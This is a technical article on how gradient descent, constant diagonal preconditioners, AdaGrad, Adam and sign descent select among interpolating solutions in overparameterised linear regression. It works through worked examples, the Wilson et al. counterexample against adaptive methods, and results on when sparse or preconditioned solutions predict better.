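# Diagonal linear networks and the sparsity bias of preconditioned and adaptive gradient methods

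## Why the training method decides which solution is found

A diagonal linear network is a linear regression model that builds each coefficient from several trainable weights, as a product or a difference of products. It represents the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent usually takes it to different coefficients. On the ordinary model, AdaGrad and Adam, training methods that rescale the step in each coordinate by the size of the gradients there, also reach coefficients that plain gradient descent would not. Both approaches multiply each coordinate of the gradient by its own positive factor. The question is when these factors lead to a sparse solution, meaning one with few non-zero coefficients, and when a sparse solution predicts well.

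### Many interpolators, one answer

The matrix $X$ has one row for each of $n$ training examples and one column for each of $d$ features. The vector $y$ holds the $n$ targets, and training adjusts the coefficient vector $\beta$ to lower the squared loss $L(\beta) = \tfrac12\|X\beta - y\|_2^2$. A $\beta$ that satisfies $X\beta = y$ exactly is called an interpolator. If $d$ is larger than $n$ and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, there are infinitely many interpolators. Adding any nonzero vector $z$ with $Xz = 0$ to one of them gives another.

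Every interpolator has zero loss, so the loss cannot rank them, even though they give different predictions on new inputs. A training run still ends at one of them. The method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some interpolators rather than others without an explicit penalty in the loss. Interest in the subject comes from deep learning. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) recounts that neural networks with far more parameters than examples often predict well even without explicit regularisation, and that many researchers suspect the training algorithm favours solutions that predict well, although implicit bias does not have to be helpful.

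The smallest useful case has one equation and two unknowns:

$$\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2.$$

Its interpolators form a line in the plane, and a different point on that line is smallest under each of three norms. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value.

| Interpolator | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm | $\ell_\infty$ norm | |
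|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | minimum $\ell_1$ |
| $(0.4,\ 0.8)$ | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.8 | minimum $\ell_2$ |
| $(2/3,\ 2/3)$ | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 | minimum $\ell_\infty$ |
| $(2,\ 0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | sparse, but minimal in no norm |

The norms select different solutions because they increase differently as a coordinate grows. A unit of $\beta_2$ contributes twice as much to the left-hand side as a unit of $\beta_1$. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, each unit adds the same amount whatever the coordinate's size, so the minimum-norm solution puts everything on $\beta_2$. Under the squared $\ell_2$ norm, a small increase from zero adds almost nothing and later increases add more, so the solution uses both coordinates. Under $\ell_\infty$, only the largest coordinate counts, so the other can grow to match it without increasing the norm, and the solution makes them equal.

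The same contrast holds in any dimension. If an interpolator has more than $n$ non-zero coordinates, the corresponding columns of $X$ are linearly dependent, so some non-zero $z$ supported on those coordinates satisfies $Xz = 0$. Moving along $z$ or $-z$ preserves the fit and changes the $\ell_1$ norm at a constant rate until a coordinate reaches zero. One of these directions can therefore be followed until a coordinate reaches zero without increasing the norm. Repeating this step from a minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator gives one with at most $n$ non-zero coordinates, however large $d$ is. But the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator is $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, a weighted sum of the training inputs, and on generic data all its coordinates are non-zero.

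### When a sparse solution predicts better

Suppose the targets come from a sparse vector, $y = X\beta^\ast$, where $\beta^\ast$ has $r$ non-zero coordinates. Finding the sparsest interpolator is NP-hard, but minimising $\ell_1$ is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Results in compressive sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, establish when the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator equals $\beta^\ast$. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give the exact condition, called the null space property. It requires that, for every non-zero $z$ with $Xz = 0$ and every set $S$ of at most $r$ coordinates, the entries of $z$ inside $S$ have a smaller $\ell_1$ norm than the entries outside.

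The two-variable example, whose null vectors are the multiples of $(2, -1)$, fails this test for targets supported on the first coordinate, because it would need $2 < 1$. For targets supported on the second coordinate the comparison is $1 < 2$, which holds, and $\ell_1$ minimisation recovers $(0,1)$. If the true solution were $(2,0)$, which is just as sparse, $\ell_1$ minimisation would still return $(0,1)$. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm therefore favours coordinates whose features take large values, and anything that rescales coordinates can change which support is recovered.

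With many random features such failures become rare. Chou and colleagues show that when $X$ has independent Gaussian entries, on the order of $r\log(ed/r)$ examples suffice to recover every $r$-sparse target with high probability. Up to a constant, no set of linear measurements can use fewer if recovery must also tolerate noise and small departures from sparsity. The minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator needs far more examples. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) report that for Gaussian inputs, a little noise and a target with $r$ equal non-zero entries, about $r\log d$ examples are enough for minimum $\ell_1$, while minimum $\ell_2$ needs on the order of $d$.

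The gap arises because, without noise, the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator is the projection of $\beta^\ast$ onto the row space of $X$, the $n$-dimensional space that the training inputs span. For Gaussian inputs this is a random subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, so the projection keeps on average a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of $\beta^\ast$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $r = 5$, $r\log d$ is about 46, but even with 100 examples the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution would keep on average only one per cent of the squared length of $\beta^\ast$ and do hardly better than predicting zero everywhere.

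Noise weakens the case for sparsity, because an interpolator has to fit the noise too. *Tight bounds for minimum $\ell_1$-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) proved that for sparse targets, uncorrelated Gaussian features of equal variance and $d$ much larger than $n$, the prediction error of the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator is of order $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The error goes to zero as $d/n$ grows, but slowly, so going from a hundred features per example to ten thousand only halves it. *When Does $\ell_2$-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) finds the same order when the true coefficients are all zero, so the model fits only noise.

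Minimum $\ell_1$ interpolation can handle noise worse than minimum $\ell_2$ because its solutions are sparse. The noise in $n$ targets has total energy of about $\sigma^2 n$, and *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) points out that a sparse interpolator must absorb all of it with few coefficients. The paper proves that the excess error of minimum $\ell_1$ can be much larger than that of minimum $\ell_2$, which does less damage by spreading the noise over thousands of coordinates. Yet Wang and colleagues note that the error of minimum $\ell_2$ vanishes under noise only when the features are effectively low-dimensional. A bias towards small $\ell_1$ norm is therefore worth having when the target is sparse, the features are many and truly distinct, and the noise is modest.

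### Three kinds of preconditioner

The gradient of the squared loss is $g = X^\top(X\beta - y)$, a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size vanishes, follows $d\beta/dt = -g$, so the change in $\beta$ from its starting point always stays in the row space of $X$. Gradient flow can therefore reach only one interpolator, the one nearest the starting point in Euclidean distance. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Direction Matters* that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, has the same property, since each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's input. In the running example, every gradient is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so a run from zero moves along that direction to $(0.4, 0.8)$.

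Methods that rescale coordinates fit the more general form

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -P\,g,$$

where $P$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the diagonal preconditioner. What the theory can say depends on where $P$ comes from. It may be constant, as when a user fixes a separate learning rate for each feature. It may be a function of the current $\beta$, so that, for instance, large coefficients move faster than small ones. Or it may depend on the gradients that the method has met along the way, as in AdaGrad and Adam.

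Training a diagonal linear network applies a preconditioner that depends on $\beta$. The standard two-layer network sets $\beta = u\odot u - v\odot v$, where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate and every entry of $u$ and $v$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. Gradient flow on $u$ and $v$ then multiplies coordinate $i$ of $g$ by $4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$, which depends only on $\beta_i$ and $\alpha$.

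### Mirror flow and the nearest interpolator

For constant $P$, and for $P$ whose $i$-th entry depends only on $\beta_i$, one theorem identifies the end point. Choose a convex function $R$ whose second derivative in each coordinate is the inverse of the preconditioner, $\nabla^2 R(\beta) = P(\beta)^{-1}$. Integrating $1/P_i$ twice always produces one. By the chain rule the flow becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\beta) = -g.$$

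This is a mirror flow with potential $R$. The loss gradient now sets the rate of change of $\nabla R(\beta)$ instead of $\beta$. A constant $P$ gives the quadratic potential $R(\beta) = \tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i^2/P_i$, and the two-layer diagonal network gives a potential called hyperbolic entropy.

The matching notion of distance is the Bregman divergence, the gap at $\beta$ between $R$ and the tangent to $R$ at a reference point $\beta'$:

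$$D_R(\beta, \beta') = R(\beta) - R(\beta') - \langle \nabla R(\beta'),\, \beta - \beta'\rangle.$$

The Bregman divergence of $R$ is never negative, and for strictly convex $R$ it is zero only when the two points coincide. With $R = \tfrac12\|\beta\|_2^2$ it is half the squared Euclidean distance. It is not symmetric in general.

Suppose a mirror flow starts at $\beta_0$ and converges to an interpolator $\beta_\infty$. Adding up all the movement of $\nabla R$ gives

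$$\nabla R(\beta_\infty) - \nabla R(\beta_0) = -\int_0^\infty X^\top(X\beta(t) - y)\,dt = X^\top\nu$$

for some vector $\nu$, because every gradient lies in the row space of $X$. Let $\beta'$ be any other interpolator. Writing out the definitions shows that

$$D_R(\beta',\beta_0) = D_R(\beta',\beta_\infty) + D_R(\beta_\infty,\beta_0) + \langle X^\top\nu,\ \beta' - \beta_\infty\rangle.$$

The last term equals $\langle \nu, X\beta' - X\beta_\infty\rangle = \langle\nu, y - y\rangle = 0$. Hence $D_R(\beta',\beta_0)$ exceeds $D_R(\beta_\infty,\beta_0)$ by $D_R(\beta',\beta_\infty)$, which is positive. The flow therefore converges to the interpolator closest to its starting point in Bregman divergence. If it starts where $\nabla R = 0$, the divergence from the start equals $R$ up to a constant, so the flow converges to the interpolator with the smallest $R$.

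The proof assumes convergence. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) proves it by tracking the divergence $D_R(\beta',\beta(t))$ from the current point $\beta(t)$ to an interpolator $\beta'$. The time derivative of this divergence is $-\|X\beta(t)-y\|_2^2$, so the divergence decreases until the loss reaches zero, and the rate is the same for every interpolator.

The running example shows how a potential can produce sparsity. Suppose both coefficients are positive and each moves at a speed proportional to its size, so $P = \mathrm{diag}(\beta_1,\beta_2)$. Then $\nabla R(\beta) = (\log\beta_1, \log\beta_2)$, and $R$ is the entropy $\sum_i(\beta_i\log\beta_i - \beta_i)$. Since $\nabla R$ can only move along $(1,2)$, a flow from $(a,a)$ must end at $(aq, aq^2)$, where $q$ solves $aq + 2aq^2 = 2$. The endpoint is $(0.78, 0.61)$ for $a = 1$, $(0.098, 0.951)$ for $a = 0.01$,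 and $(0.010, 0.995)$ for $a = 0.0001$, which is close to the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution $(0,1)$.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, expands the divergence to show why:

$$D_R(\beta, a\mathbf 1) = \sum_i \beta_i\log\beta_i + \Big(\log\tfrac1a - 1\Big)\|\beta\|_1 + ad.$$

As $a$ shrinks, the coefficient of the $\ell_1$ norm grows without limit while the entropy term does not change. But the coefficient grows only logarithmically, so a strong preference for small $\ell_1$ norm can require a very small initialization.

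Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that the result also holds for any finite step sizes that lead to an interpolator, provided each step updates $\nabla R(\beta)$ directly. Updating $\beta$ itself instead, with $\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta P(\beta_t)g_t$ and step size $\eta$, is a different algorithm unless $R$ is quadratic. When they ran this algorithm with the entropy potential on the equation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 1$, always starting from $(1,1)$, different step sizes led to different interpolators.

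### Preconditioners built from past gradients

AdaGrad keeps a running sum of squared gradients for each coordinate and divides by its square root:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + g_t\odot g_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{s_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Squares, roots and divisions act on each coordinate separately, and the small stability constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Since the sum never decreases, the factor on each coordinate never increases.

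Adam replaces the sum by a moving average, which lets old gradients fade, and also averages the gradient itself. With decay rates $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ between 0 and 1,

$$m_t = \rho_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\rho_1)g_t, \qquad s_t = \rho_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\rho_2)\,g_t\odot g_t,$$

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t}+\varepsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\rho_1^t},\quad \hat s_t = \frac{s_t}{1-\rho_2^t}.$$

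The last two corrections make up for starting both averages at zero. Adam uses the averaged gradient $\hat m_t$ instead of the current gradient $g$, so its update has the form $-Pg$ exactly only when $\rho_1 = 0$.

Sign descent discards the magnitudes altogether:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

Sign descent uses the preconditioner $1/|g_{t,i}|$, computed from the latest gradient alone. Adam with $\rho_1 = \rho_2 = \varepsilon = 0$ is sign descent, so theorists often use sign descent as a simplified model of Adam.

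The row-space argument fails for these methods because multiplying $g_t$ by factors that change with the gradients can push $\beta$ out of the row space, and in general no fixed potential $R$ undoes the change. In the running example, both coordinates of the gradient always have the same sign, so sign descent starting from zero moves along $(1,1)$ and, with small steps, ends next to $(2/3, 2/3)$. This is the minimum-$\ell_\infty$ solution and the least sparse of the three.

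Sign descent may not minimise the $\ell_\infty$ norm in general, even though it moves in the direction of steepest descent for that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two equations and three unknowns in which steepest descent for the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm does not reach the interpolator of smallest $\ell_{4/3}$ norm, even as the step size goes to zero. They also expect any description of AdaGrad's end point on the squared loss to depend on the step size.

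## Linear regression with a diagonal preconditioner, AdaGrad or Adam

In a linear model with one trainable weight per coefficient, gradient descent with a constant diagonal preconditioner is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on rescaled coefficients. AdaGrad and Adam are harder to describe because their scaling factors depend on the gradients encountered during training.

### Constant factors give a weighted ℓ2 norm

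Let gradient flow start at zero and follow $d\beta/dt = -PX^\top(X\beta - y)$ with a fixed diagonal $P$. This is the mirror flow with the quadratic potential $\tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i^2/P_i$, so it ends at the interpolator with the smallest value of $\sum_i \beta_i^2/P_i$. Every increment of $\beta$ is $P$ times a vector in the row space of $X$, so the end point has the form $PX^\top\nu$. Fitting the data requires $XPX^\top\nu = y$, which gives

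$$\beta_P = PX^\top(XPX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) states this result and notes that discrete steps of a suitable size, stochastic gradients and momentum all lead to the same point.

The same solution comes from multiplying feature $i$ by $\sqrt{P_i}$, running plain gradient descent, and converting the coefficients back to the original scale. A coordinate with a large $P_i$ is penalized less, so it accounts for more of the fit.

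In the running example, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, take $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$. Then $PX^\top = (1, 8)^\top$ and $XPX^\top = 17$, so the flow ends at $\tfrac{2}{17}(1, 8) \approx (0.118, 0.941)$. This is closer to the sparse solution $(0, 1)$ than $(0.4, 0.8)$, where plain gradient flow ends. With $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, p)$, the first coefficient is $2/(1+4p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p = 50$ and is not zero for any finite $p$.

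This holds in any dimension, because coordinate $i$ of $\beta_P$ is $P_i$ times the inner product of the $i$-th column of $X$ with $\nu$, which is nonzero on generic data. To get a nearly sparse answer from a constant preconditioner, a user must already know which features matter, since the factors have to be larger on those features. Swapping the factors in the example, to $P = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, gives $(1, 0.5)$.

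### AdaGrad and Adam on one equation

AdaGrad and Adam compute the factors from the gradients, and in the running example the resulting factors are bad for sparsity. Every gradient in this example is $\rho\,(1, 2)$, where $\rho = \beta_1 + 2\beta_2 - 2$. AdaGrad's running sum of squared gradients is therefore a multiple of $(1, 4)$, and its square root is a multiple of $(1, 2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, dividing the gradient by this root gives two equal coordinates.

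Full-batch Adam does the same, because its averaged gradient and the root of its averaged squared gradients are both multiples of $(1, 2)$. The second feature changes the prediction twice as much per unit of coefficient, and the division in both methods cancels this advantage. Both therefore follow sign descent from zero along the diagonal to $(2/3, 2/3)$, provided Adam's step size shrinks, since Adam may otherwise keep overshooting.

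Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved a general version, which also covers RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that divides by a moving average of squared gradients. Suppose some number $c$ satisfies

$$X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y) = c\,y.$$

Then, if the methods start from zero with $\varepsilon = 0$, every gradient is a multiple of $X^\top y$. Dividing by the magnitudes of past gradients leaves only the signs of the entries of $X^\top y$, and the methods converge to $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)/c$. In the running example, $c = 3/2$.

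This limit is also a minimum-$\ell_\infty$ interpolator. Any interpolator $\beta'$ satisfies

$$\|y\|_2^2 = (X^\top y)^\top\beta' \le \|X^\top y\|_1\,\|\beta'\|_\infty,$$

and a vector proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ turns the inequality into an equality. Every feature with a non-zero correlation to the targets, however weak, gets a coefficient of the same magnitude.

Coordinate descent, by contrast, changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. This makes it steepest descent for the $\ell_1$ norm, and in the running example it goes straight to $(0, 1)$. Gunasekar and colleagues relate it to the $\ell_1$ regularisation path, the minimisers of $L(\beta) + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$ as $\lambda$ falls to zero. If every coefficient changes monotonically along that path, a version of coordinate descent with infinitesimal steps follows it to the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. Otherwise,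 coordinate descent can leave the path and end at a solution with a larger $\ell_1$ norm.

### Several equations, and no fixed norm

The number $c$ always exists when there is a single equation with a non-zero target. With $n$ equations, it exists only if the entries of $X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ are exactly proportional to the targets, which is not the case for ordinary data.

Without this coincidence the changing factors push the run out of the row space, and the end point depends on the path.

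Two equations are enough to see this. Take the data that Gunasekar and colleagues used for the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm,

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 = 1, \qquad \beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 10,$$

and run sign descent on them from zero with very small steps. It first moves along $(1,1,1)$ and reaches $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$, where the first equation holds and the third gradient coordinate changes sign. It then moves along $(1,1,-1)$ to $(2.58, 2.58, -1.92)$, where the first gradient coordinate reaches zero. Finally it moves along $(-1,1,-1)$ and stops at $(0.33, 4.83, -4.17)$.

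The minimum-$\ell_\infty$ interpolator is $(1, 4.5, -4.5)$, so sign descent did not reach it. Its solution happens to be the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator. In the running example its solution minimises $\ell_\infty$, so sign descent does not minimise either norm in general.

The stability constant $\varepsilon$ adds another dependence. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, study methods that apply a fixed function to the current gradient before each step. One of them is Adam without momentum or memory:

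$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{|g_t| + \varepsilon},$$

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. While the gradients are much larger than $\varepsilon$, this is close to sign descent. Near the end of training they are much smaller than $\varepsilon$, and it becomes gradient descent with step size $\eta/\varepsilon$.

For very small steps from zero, the running example has an exact answer. Integrating the two speeds gives

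$$\beta_1 = \frac23 - \frac{\varepsilon}{9}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{12}{5\varepsilon}\Big).$$

| $\varepsilon$ | End point |
|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.667, 0.667)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0.631, 0.685)$ |
| 1 | $(0.531, 0.735)$ |
| $\infty$ | $(0.4, 0.8)$ |

Raising $\varepsilon$ moves the answer from the minimum-$\ell_\infty$ solution to the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution. No value of $\varepsilon$ brings it closer to $(0,1)$ than gradient descent gets.

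Once the factors depend on the size of the gradient, the step size matters even with one equation. Ghane and colleagues prove this for a rule that adds to the gradient a copy with every coordinate shrunk towards zero by 1, and set to zero if it was smaller than 1. They start at $(1,1)$ and solve $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 0$. The first gradient is $(3, 6)$, so the rule moves by $-\eta\,(5, 11)$. For $\eta$ between $5/54$ and $7/54$, all later gradients are too small for the shrunken copy to contribute, and plain gradient descent finishes the run. The end point is

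$$\tfrac15\,(2 + 2\eta,\ -1 - \eta),$$

which is different for every step size in that range. The differences are small, though. Plain gradient descent ends at $(0.4, -0.2)$, and the largest step in the range gives about $(0.452, -0.226)$.

They then tested the simplified Adam rule on 100 random Gaussian equations in 200 unknowns, with a dense Gaussian target, a little noise, a random start of norm about 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. They varied $\eta$ and compared each end point with the one for $\eta = 0.005$. The end point moved with the step size but stayed the same distance from the gradient descent solution. In a second experiment they fixed the step size and varied $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the end point was about equally far from the interpolator nearest the start in $\ell_2$ distance and the one nearest in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Over the whole experiment, the $\ell_2$-nearest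 interpolator was the best match. Since the target was dense, neither experiment tests sparse recovery.

There is a limit on how far the simplified rule can stray. For some constant $C$,

$$\|\beta_\infty - \beta_{\mathrm{GD}}\|_2 \le C\,\|\beta_0 - \beta_{\mathrm{GD}}\|_2,$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{GD}}$ is the interpolator that gradient descent would reach from the same start $\beta_0$. Ghane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning from a point already close to $\beta_{\mathrm{GD}}$ need not give a very different solution. The bound says little about Adam at its usual settings, however. For a loss averaged over $n$ examples they require $\eta < n\varepsilon$. With 100 examples and the common default $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, that means a step size below one millionth.

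Rescaling the whole gradient by one number, unlike rescaling its coordinates differently, does not change which interpolator the method reaches. Ghane and colleagues prove that normalised gradient descent (with a small constant in the denominator) and gradient clipping reach the same solution as gradient descent, even with mini-batches, if the steps are small enough.

### A problem built to make adaptive methods fail

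Wilson and colleagues used their lemma to build a classification problem that gradient descent solves but AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam do not. Each label $y_i$ is $1$ with probability $p$, slightly above one half, and $-1$ otherwise. The model is linear regression on the labels, and the sign of its output is the predicted class.

- The first feature equals the label.
- The second and third features always equal 1.
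- Each example also has its own block of five features, which are zero for every other example. A positive example has a 1 in one of them, and a negative example has a 1 in all five.

This problem is sparse, since only the first feature helps on new data. The vector $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ fits every training label, and no interpolator has a smaller $\ell_1$ norm.

We find the adaptive solution from the signs of the entries of $X^\top y$. The first entry is $n$, because the first feature equals the label in every example. The second and third entries are the number of positive examples minus the number of negative ones, which is positive with high probability when $n$ is large. The entry for a private feature that equals 1 in example $i$ is $y_i$. The signs are therefore $1, 1, 1$ on the shared features and $y_i$ on these private ones.

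The inner product of this sign vector with a positive training example is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, and with a negative one it is $-1 + 2 - 5 = -4$. The lemma's condition therefore holds with $c = 4$, and the adaptive methods converge to coefficients of $\pm 1/4$ on every feature that occurs in the training set.

A new example shares only the first three features with the training set, so the model's output is $(y + 2)/4$, which is $3/4$ for a positive example and $1/4$ for a negative one. Both outputs are positive, so the model labels every new example positive and is wrong with probability $1 - p$, which can be arbitrarily close to one half.

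With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution instead has a coefficient of 0.966 on the first feature, 0.013 on each constant feature, and 0.008 or $-0.012$ on each private feature. New positive examples score about 0.99 and new negative ones about $-0.94$, so it makes no errors. Gradient descent benefits here because the gradient for a feature that agrees with 100 labels is 100 times as large as the gradient for a feature that occurs once, a difference that adaptive scaling removes.

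Wilson and colleagues chose the numbers of private features so that the lemma would apply. Their example therefore proves that a large gap is possible but doesn't show how common such gaps are. They argue that real data often have the same main properties, with a few frequent and informative features among many rare ones that fit individual training examples by accident.

### The network experiments and the replies about tuning

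The same paper compared the methods on four neural network tasks, with five runs per setting. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. On a character-level language model of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, but RMSProp's was only slightly higher. On one of two parsing tasks, Adam's best score of 91.11 almost matched SGD's 91.24. On the other, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out text.

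These results made the paper influential, and the main reply was about tuning. Wilson and colleagues had tuned only the initial step size and its decay, leaving everything else at default values. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) objected that this left $\varepsilon$ untuned. When $\varepsilon$ is very large, Adam's denominator is nearly constant, and with a matching learning rate Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Adam therefore cannot do worse than SGD with momentum if it is tuned thoroughly enough. Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters on seven tasks and found that adaptive methods never did worse than SGD or momentum. They could also change the rankings of earlier comparisons by changing the search space.

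This reply is stronger against the practical advice than against the theory. A tuned Adam may match momentum because tuning has moved it towards momentum, so a tie in test error does not show that the coordinate scaling was harmless. The constructed example also still holds at default settings, where an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ hardly matters until the training error is already tiny. Researchers also disagree about how to account for tuning effort. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that comparisons based on random hyperparameter search can over-emphasise tuning and make optimisers look worse than they are in practice.

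Wang and Wiens (2020), in *AdaSGD*, tried to separate Adam's adaptation of the overall learning rate from its adaptation of each coordinate's rate. Their method adjusts one global learning rate as Adam does but keeps the gradient's coordinates in their original proportions, so in least squares it retains the minimum-norm solution. They tuned the learning rate and an $\ell_2$ penalty for each method.

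| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 94.20% | 123.5 |
| Adam | 93.43% | 108.4 |
| AdaSGD | 94.00% | 110.0 |

On the language task, the global rate alone recovered most of Adam's advantage over SGD. The model was a small recurrent network trained for 15 passes over the data, so this result is weak evidence about larger models. It fits the linear theory, in which the overall speed and the relative speeds of the coordinates have separate effects.

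### When preconditioning lowers the prediction error

Gradient descent generalises better in the constructed example, but Amari and colleagues found that either method can generalise better when the preconditioner is constant. They computed the error exactly in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together with $d/n$ tending to $\gamma > 1$. They compared gradient descent, where $P$ is the identity, with natural gradient descent, where $P = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix of the features. When the features are uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is diagonal and using it amounts to scaling every feature to unit variance.

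The expected error is the sum of a variance and a bias. The variance is the error from fitting noise in the labels, and it does not depend on the true coefficients. The bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise.

Natural gradient descent has the lowest variance of any preconditioner in the class they study. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its variance tends to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1},$$

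which is $\sigma^2$ with two features per example and $\sigma^2/10$ with eleven. Gradient descent does worse when the features have unequal variances, because it fits the noise mostly with the high-variance features, and those affect predictions most. If part of the target depends on features that the model does not see, that part acts like extra label noise, and it too favours natural gradient descent.

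Suppose the features are uncorrelated and the true coefficients are random, with mean zero and no correlation between them. The best $P_i$ is then proportional to the average square of the true coefficient $\beta^\ast_i$. This is because the solution $\beta_P$ is linear in $y$, and the best linear estimate from noiseless data depends on the coefficients only through their average squares. Setting each $P_i$ to the average square of $\beta^\ast_i$ makes $\beta_P$ equal to that estimate.

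If all coefficients have the same average square, gradient descent has the lowest bias. If each coefficient's average square is inversely proportional to its feature's variance, natural gradient descent has the lowest bias as well as the lowest variance. Amari and colleagues also studied the cases in between, where the average squared coefficient is proportional to the feature's variance raised to a power $r$. Gradient descent has the lower bias when $r$ is above some threshold between $-1$ and $0$, and natural gradient descent does when $r$ is below it.

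Suppose the target has a few non-zero coefficients with random signs, and every coordinate is equally likely to be non-zero. The squared coefficients then all have the same average, so by this result the best constant preconditioner for bias is the identity. It gives the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator, which recovers sparse targets poorly. Constant factors therefore cannot exploit sparsity when the positions of the non-zero coefficients are unknown. The factors have to respond to the data during training to do so.

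With noisy labels and coefficients of equal average size, different preconditioners minimize the bias and the variance, and $P = \Sigma^{-a}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 can give a lower error than either gradient descent ($a = 0$) or natural gradient descent ($a = 1$). Amari and colleagues compare $a = 1/2$ to the square root in AdaGrad and Adam. The variance grows steadily during training, so gradient descent may have the lower error if training stops early, even when natural gradient descent has the lower error at convergence.

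Experiments tested these trends on small two-layer student networks trained to imitate a teacher network. Adding label noise made both gradient descent and natural gradient descent perform worse, but gradient descent deteriorated faster. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was too complex for the student to copy.

The advantages of natural gradient descent depend on information about $\Sigma$ from outside the training set, and the experiments used 100,000 unlabelled examples to estimate it. With the training inputs alone, the natural choice is $P = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$. This matrix keeps every step in the row space, so the run still ends at the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator. The analysis does not cover AdaGrad and Adam, because their preconditioners change over time. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) extends the question from quadratic to general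 convex potentials, and gives a lower bound on the error and the potential that attains it.

### One pass over the data

Preconditioning can also help a method that never interpolates. *Improving Implicit Regularization of SGD with Preconditioning for Least Square Problems* (Su, Zou and Wu, 2024) studies SGD that uses each example once, keeps a constant step size and averages the second half of its iterates. It compares this form of SGD with ridge regression, which minimises the squared loss plus a multiple of $\|\beta\|_2^2$. Earlier work found problems where one-pass SGD needs many more examples than ridge, because SGD learns too slowly along directions in which the inputs vary little.

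Their remedy is the constant preconditioner

$$P = (bH + I)^{-1}, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

where $x$ is a random input and $b \ge 0$ is a tuning parameter. It slows the directions of large variance and leaves the small ones almost unchanged, so a larger step size becomes safe. It is diagonal only when $H$ is.

Su and colleagues prove that for every ridge penalty under which ridge generalises, there is some $b$ and some step size for which SGD's excess error is within a constant factor of ridge's, given enough examples. The result also holds, with high probability, when $H$ is estimated from unlabelled data. A user still has to find a suitable $b$ and step size, because the theorem only guarantees that they exist.

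The experiments used 200 features, noise of variance 1, and feature variances that decayed as $1/i$ or $1/i^2$. When all true coefficients were 1, ridge beat plain SGD, and preconditioned SGD matched ridge. When the coefficients decayed as $1/i$ or $1/i^{10}$, plain SGD matched or beat ridge, and preconditioning improved it further.

Ridge is not always a demanding standard. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) notes that gradient descent without a preconditioner is strictly better than ridge on some problems. Ridge also shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, so matching it does not require finding a sparse solution, even when the target is as concentrated as $1/i^{10}$.

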